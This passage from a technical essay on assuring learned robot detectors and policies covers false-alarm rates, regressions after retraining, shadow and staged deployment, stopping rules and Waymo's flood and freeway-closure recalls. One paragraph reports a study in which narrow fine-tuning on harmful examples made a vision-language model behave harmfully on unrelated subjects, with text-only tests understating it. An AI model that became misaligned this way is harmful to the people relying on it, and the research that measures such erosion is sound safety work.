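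*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such guarantees hold in 14 experiments with different sets of familiar and new tasks. A standard conformal method kept false alarms within the intended rate in 57% to 71% of the experiments on familiar tasks, depending on the rate, and in at most 21% on new ones. The paper's own method also sets a limit on missed failures, and counts a failure as caught only if the alarm comes before it happens. It sets no threshold when the data can't support both limits, which happened in four to seven of the 14 experiments. When it did set one, both limits always held on familiar tasks, and the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of cases on new tasks.

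The refusals may be the most useful part of this result, because a team learns before deployment that its detector isn't good enough. Detection is still weak in the hardest conditions. On a real robot with a new task, the new detector scored 25.8 out of 100 for catching failures early, while one that raised alarms at random at the start of each attempt would score about 20.

Agia's approach, by contrast, needs no examples of failure. One of his monitors checks whether the policy's successive plans agree where they overlap, since inconsistent plans are often a sign of failure. This check would not help with the kneeling picker, because a policy that receives no report of a person in its way can drive towards her with consistent plans.

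Any such detector would also struggle in the warehouse because failures there are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of the policy's failures and gives a false alarm on 10% of the other demands. On a typical day, the policy fails on one demand in 1,000, so the detector would raise about 100 false alarms for each failure it caught. Podolinsky and colleagues could promise that at least 58% of alarms were genuine because the robots in their experiments failed far more often. The warehouse staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and even if they didn't, the detector would still miss about 30 failures a year.

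## Checking again after retraining and during service

Suppose the warehouse team asks 20 people to kneel behind pallets, finds that the detector misses most of them, and retrains it on pictures of kneeling people. The fault that caused three failures a year may now be gone. But most of the team's evidence is about the old detector, and the new one may fail in situations the old one handled.

### Why retraining is hard to contain

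When a programmer changes a line of code, an engineer can compare the old and new files, find the parts of the program that use that line, and focus the tests there. This can miss an interaction, as it may have before Waymo's school-bus recall, but it narrows the search. The engineer can't narrow the search this way after retraining, because retraining changes weights that the network uses for every picture.

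A detector with two weights is enough to show the problem. It adds the first weight to its score if it finds an upright outline and the second if it finds clothing near the floor, and it reports a person if the score is above 0.5. For simplicity, the weights must add up to 1. Retraining changes the first weight from 0.6 to 0.4 and the second from 0.4 to 0.6.

| Person in the aisle | What the camera can see | Old score | New score |
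|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in full view | Outline and clothing near the floor | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Kneeling behind a pallet | Clothing near the floor | 0.4 (missed) | 0.6 |
| Standing behind a loaded trolley | Upright outline | 0.6 | 0.4 (missed) |

The new detector finds the kneeling picker but misses the one behind the trolley, even though none of the new pictures showed a trolley. A real network has far more weights and can often learn a new case without losing an old one, but nobody can tell by reading the weights whether it has lost one.

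Developers can freeze most of the network, or train a small set of extra weights and leave the originals alone. Either method reduces how many numbers change, but any picture can still be affected because every picture passes through the part that changed.

### What robots lose in fine-tuning

*Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) measured this kind of loss on ten simulated robot tasks, which a policy learned one after another. With plain fine-tuning, success rates on the nine earlier tasks ended an average of 85 percentage points below their best levels. One task lost only 32 points, while another went from complete success to complete failure. The paper reports an average loss of 76.8 points because it also counts the newest task, which had not yet been followed by any further training.

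Retraining on even a small amount of new data can make a policy worse. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that a policy fine-tuned on 30 demonstrations of picking up a green cube became worse at following instructions and relied more on what it saw. Adding recordings of the original policy performing its old tasks to the new training data reduced this decline.

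A less alarming result comes from *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), which reports that large policies already trained on a great deal of data forget surprisingly little as they continue to learn. But *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) found severe forgetting in policies fine-tuned on a succession of real demonstrations. It argues that reported success at avoiding forgetting can depend on information that a robot would not have in real use.

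Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that the robot's main task doesn't test. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) trained a general vision model on robot movements alone, and its score on a test of recognising objects in pictures fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would have scored far higher because the questions were yes-or-no, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions did not prevent the decline. *Actions as Language* (2025), which wrote the robot's actions as text to resemble the model's earlier training data, kept more than 85% of the original performance on similar questions.

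Safe behaviour can disappear in the same way. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned a model that reads images and text on harmful examples from a narrow subject. It began to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects, and the damage was substantial even when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. This happened even though they trained only a small set of extra weights and left the original weights unchanged. The model scored about 71 for misalignment in tests with images but only 41 in tests with text alone, so a team that repeated only the more convenient text tests would have underestimated the damage. The model did not control a robot, and no maker of warehouse robots would train on harmful examples on purpose.

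An assessor could not use any of these figures as the warehouse detector's rate of forgetting, because they vary too much with the network, the data and the training method. They also describe losses large enough to show up in a few dozen attempts. If retraining made the detector miss one extra person in 10,000, its success rate would drop by 0.01 percentage points. No experiment of that size could detect such a drop, but it would mean 30 more failures a year.

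### Comparing the versions scenario by scenario

The team can begin by sorting its existing evidence. The braking tests still hold, because retraining the detector does not affect the brakes. The proof that the policy brakes when the reported distance is less than a metre also holds, as long as the policy's weights and input units stay the same. If the team had retrained the policy, it would have to run the verifier again. The 200 runs with the carton and all the months of service concern the old detector. If the maker has fitted a guard, the analysis of the guard's program still holds, but the team needs a new failure rate to multiply by its doubt about the guard.

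It then runs both detectors on the same scenarios. Suppose there are 1,000 of these, with the following results.

| | New version stops the robot | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version stops the robot | 985 | 3 |
| Old version fails | 5 | 7 |

The number of failures falls from 12 to 10. As in a sequential test, only the eight scenarios on which the versions disagree count. If neither version were better, each of these would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. A four-four split would then have a probability of 70/256, and any other split is at least as uneven as five to three:

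$$P(\text{split at least as uneven as 5 to 3}) = 1-\frac{\binom{8}{4}}{2^8} = 1-\frac{70}{256} \approx 0.73$$

A difference this large would arise by chance about 73% of the time. With eight disagreements, that figure would fall below 5% only if all eight favoured the new version. A seven-to-one split would still give 7%.

For safety, the total matters less than what the three broken scenarios have in common. Suppose the five repaired scenarios all show kneeling people, who account for one demand in 100,000, and the three broken ones all show people behind loaded trolleys, who account for one in 10,000. Retraining would then remove three failures a year and add as many as 30, making the warehouse more dangerous even though the test score improved.

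The team should first check that the three failures are real regressions. Two runs of a physical scene are never identical, so a robot close to its limit may stop in one run and fail to stop in the next, even with the same software. Running the old version twice on all 1,000 scenarios shows how many results change for this reason alone. If the team feeds the same recorded images to the old and new detectors instead, any change in the result must come from the software.

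Only scenarios that the old detector handles correctly can reveal a regression, and many of those tested should have nothing to do with kneeling. Even if the new detector handles 1,000 such scenarios without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule it could still fail in 0.3% of similar situations. Across 300,000 demands a year, that could be 900 failures.

### Running the new version without control

Before relying on the new detector, the team can install it on the robots without connecting it to the brakes. Both detectors receive the same images, the old one still controls the brakes, and a computer records every disagreement. Using the whole fleet, the team can test the new detector on 30,000 demands in 30 working days at no extra risk to the pickers.

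People then review the disagreements to decide which detector was right. This won't reveal a person whom both detectors miss, which is a serious gap when both were trained on mostly the same pictures. To catch some of these misses, someone can look at the recording when the laser scanner registers something in the robot's path but neither detector reports a person.

The method is less informative for a policy that steers. The old policy determines where the robot goes, so the new policy's actions never affect what happens next. If the new policy were in control, a series of slightly worse turns could take the robot somewhere dangerous, but the recording would contain only the separate turns.

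### Releasing the new version in stages

The team can next let the new detector control five robots. In 30 days the robots meet 5 × 20 × 30 = 3,000 demands, and if none leads to a failure, that supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The table shows how the evidence builds up if the team then extends the detector to more robots and still sees no failures.

| Robots with the new version | Days | Demands so far | Failure rate supported | Failures a year this still allows |
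|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 300 |
| 15 | 30 | 12,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 75 |
| 50 | 30 | 42,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 21 |

Even after 90 days, the evidence falls far short of what the target of one failure in ten years requires. A staged release mainly limits the harm from a bad version. If the new detector fails once in 1,000 demands, five robots would have about three failures in the first month, whereas fifty would have about 30. There is also a 95% chance of at least one failure before the team widens the release, but someone has to notice it for the team to learn of the problem.

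Regulators also use stages. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that makers must test with a safety driver and then without one before applying to deploy their vehicles. Cars and other light vehicles need 50,000 miles of testing in each phase. Completing 50,000 miles without a particular kind of failure would support a failure rate of at most one in about 16,700 miles. At that rate, a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, could have 120 such failures a week.

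The five robots should also work in different aisles, on different shifts and with different loads, since similar demands give weaker evidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers an assessor who suspects that test results are not independent. Beyond a certain point, more tests without a failure can reduce confidence in a claimed failure rate, because a long run of successes may mean the tests were too alike. Confidence does not fall in this way if the assessor gives the software some chance of being perfect, but it still has a ceiling.

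Before the first stage, the team should keep the old weights together with the software and settings that worked with them, and practise switching back to them on a robot. Switching back would also restore the old faults, such as missing kneeling pickers, so the plan might combine the old detector with a lower speed limit.

### When earlier evidence still counts

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini developed a mathematical version of cautious release, which they call "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) summarises it. Each period of safe operation supports a prediction about a limited period ahead, and the operator widens the release only as far as that prediction justifies.

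A simple version for the warehouse starts with an assessor's probability $q$ that the detector is perfect, and assumes nothing about how often it fails if it isn't. Suppose it gets through some number of demands without a failure. For the least favourable failure rate, the chance that it will also get through the same number again is

$$\frac{2\sqrt{q}}{1+\sqrt{q}}$$

This is 97% if $q$ is 90%, and 83% if $q$ is 50%. The result is the same after a week of safe operation as after a year, but after a week it covers only the next week, and after a year it covers the next year. Going straight from five robots to fifteen for the next month triples the number of demands and lowers the 83% to 70%. For a learned detector, an assessor might set $q$ at only 1%. The formula then gives 18%, so safe operation so far would guarantee little about the next stage.

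All of this assumes that the software and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining changes the software, so the old record counts only if there is reason to think the new version is no worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues have worked out how to use earlier evidence after a change, under assumptions of this kind.

Suppose the assessor accepts that the old detector fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and is 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any trial, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is again about 10%, because of the 10% doubt. After 3,000 demands without a failure, it drops to about 1 in 43,000, or seven failures a year. The old record helps this much only because the assessor was already 90% sure that retraining had done no harm.

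Sometimes the design of a change justifies that belief. If the team keeps the weights and only lowers the score at which the detector reports a person, the detector will still report everyone it reported before. Its record of detecting people therefore carries over, although the robots will make more needless stops. The team with three broken scenarios can't make this argument. It could still claim that the new detector is no worse overall, but only if it knew how often people stand behind trolleys.

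### Monitoring and rules for stopping

Failures should be too rare to give much warning, so the team also needs to count near misses. It could count one each time the robot comes within half the required distance of a person before starting to brake. A sensor other than the detector, such as the laser scanner, has to record these events, because the detector will not record a near miss with a person it fails to detect.

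Suppose the old version had one near miss per 500 demands. Five robots with an equally good new version would average six near misses in 3,000 combined demands. The team might go back to the old version if the count reaches 12. If near misses occur at random and the rate has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is 2%. The rule has a 54% chance of detecting a rate that has doubled and a 95% chance of detecting one that has tripled. Acting as soon as the twelfth near miss occurs does not change these odds.

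Any failure to stop for a person should end the trial at once. The team needs to write down its rules for stopping before the release, because after an incident it is easy to find a reason not to count it. The team should also give the authority to stop the robots to someone other than the manager whose deliveries would be late.

The surroundings can change after the release. The manager may replace the lights, or move popular goods to the bottom shelves so that pickers kneel more often. Each month, the team can check a sample of recordings to see whether people's postures, the lighting and the loads still match the operational profile used in its tests. Agia describes a way to trace a failure to the training demonstrations that most influenced the policy, which can help the team decide what data to add or remove.

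The rules for operating a robot can also loosen gradually. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes an aircraft that uses a trained network to steer while taxiing. A safety function should disconnect the network if the aircraft strays too far from its path. If operators later let it stray farther, the paper recommends that they keep counting violations of the original limit, because otherwise the count would stay low even as the aircraft strayed more. If the warehouse manager shortens the robots' stopping distance to save time, the team should likewise keep counting near misses against the old distance.

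### Restricting the robots until a repair is ready

Retraining and checking a detector can take months. In the meantime, the maker can narrow the operating domain to avoid the situations in which the detector fails. Waymo did this in 2026 for flooded roads and freeway construction zones.

On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at a reduced speed. The flood swept it away, as FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports. That same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when flooding was likely. It decided on a recall four days later. On 11 May, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*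 (2026), NHTSA was still asking the company to describe the final remedy.

Retraining could hardly have protected 3,791 vehicles in a day. The restriction also kept cars out of the situation that the system had handled wrongly, in which the car detected the water but continued driving. The restriction works only if somebody predicts the flood. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits evidently did not keep every car out of floodwater, although these streets may not have been the fast roads that the recall covers.

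The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) reports that Waymo was providing over half a million trips a week at the time. Most passengers outside San Antonio would have noticed little except in severe weather, but service in San Antonio stopped entirely. A press report quoted in the blog post Off the Kuff's *Waymo recalls robotaxis for flood fixes* describes this as the company's longest shutdown and says that the cars resumed driving there before they took passengers again. Caution can also obstruct other drivers. According to witnesses, a Waymo car in Austin blocked a lane in early May beside water that human drivers were crossing without trouble.

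Freeway construction zones were harder to deal with. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven more cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, began installing new software on 16 June, and returned to freeways from 25 June. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms that the restriction was the interim remedy.

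The new software did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo made a change to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more cars entered lanes marked off with cones. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company stopped freeway trips elsewhere too. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that none of the closed-lane events in the November recall caused a collision or injury. The final remedy is still in development.

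Fifteen of the 24 entries in these two recalls happened on three days. Cars with identical software tend to respond to the same closure in the same way, so the number of cars overstates how many different situations the software handled badly. For the same reason, a stretch of road can go from no incidents to several within hours. Two measures could reduce the harm if people act in time. An operator could close a stretch to the rest of the fleet as soon as one car goes wrong there. California's new rules also let officials declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must leave and may not enter, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains.

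A car needs only its location to obey a ban on all freeways, but to stay out of closed lanes it has to detect which lanes are closed, which Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do. Maps can include planned roadworks but not a closure that the police set up five minutes ago. The wider ban is therefore much more dependable, though it rules out far more service. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) describes the ban as the company's second freeway pause since it began freeway trips in 2025, though its cars can still use surface streets.

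Restricting service can also reduce safety, because passengers may drive themselves instead or ride on slower streets with more pedestrians. Waymo's own data suggest that its cars are 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. If that comparison is fair, each trip a person drives instead cancels some of the safety gained from the restriction. This is a reason to lift a restriction once there is good evidence that the repair works, but a weak reason to lift it early, because people working in a closed lane have little protection from a car that drives through it at speed.

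The warehouse maker could have used a similar restriction while it retrained the detector. Suppose 90% of the kneeling happens while pickers restock the bottom shelves, which takes two hours of the 16-hour day. Keeping the robots out of those aisles during restocking would cut the failures from three a year to 0.3, but the robots would lose an eighth of their working time there. If staff forgot to mark the aisle as closed one time in five, there would be 0.84 failures a year. A gate that the pickers have to close before the shelves unlock would rely less on memory.
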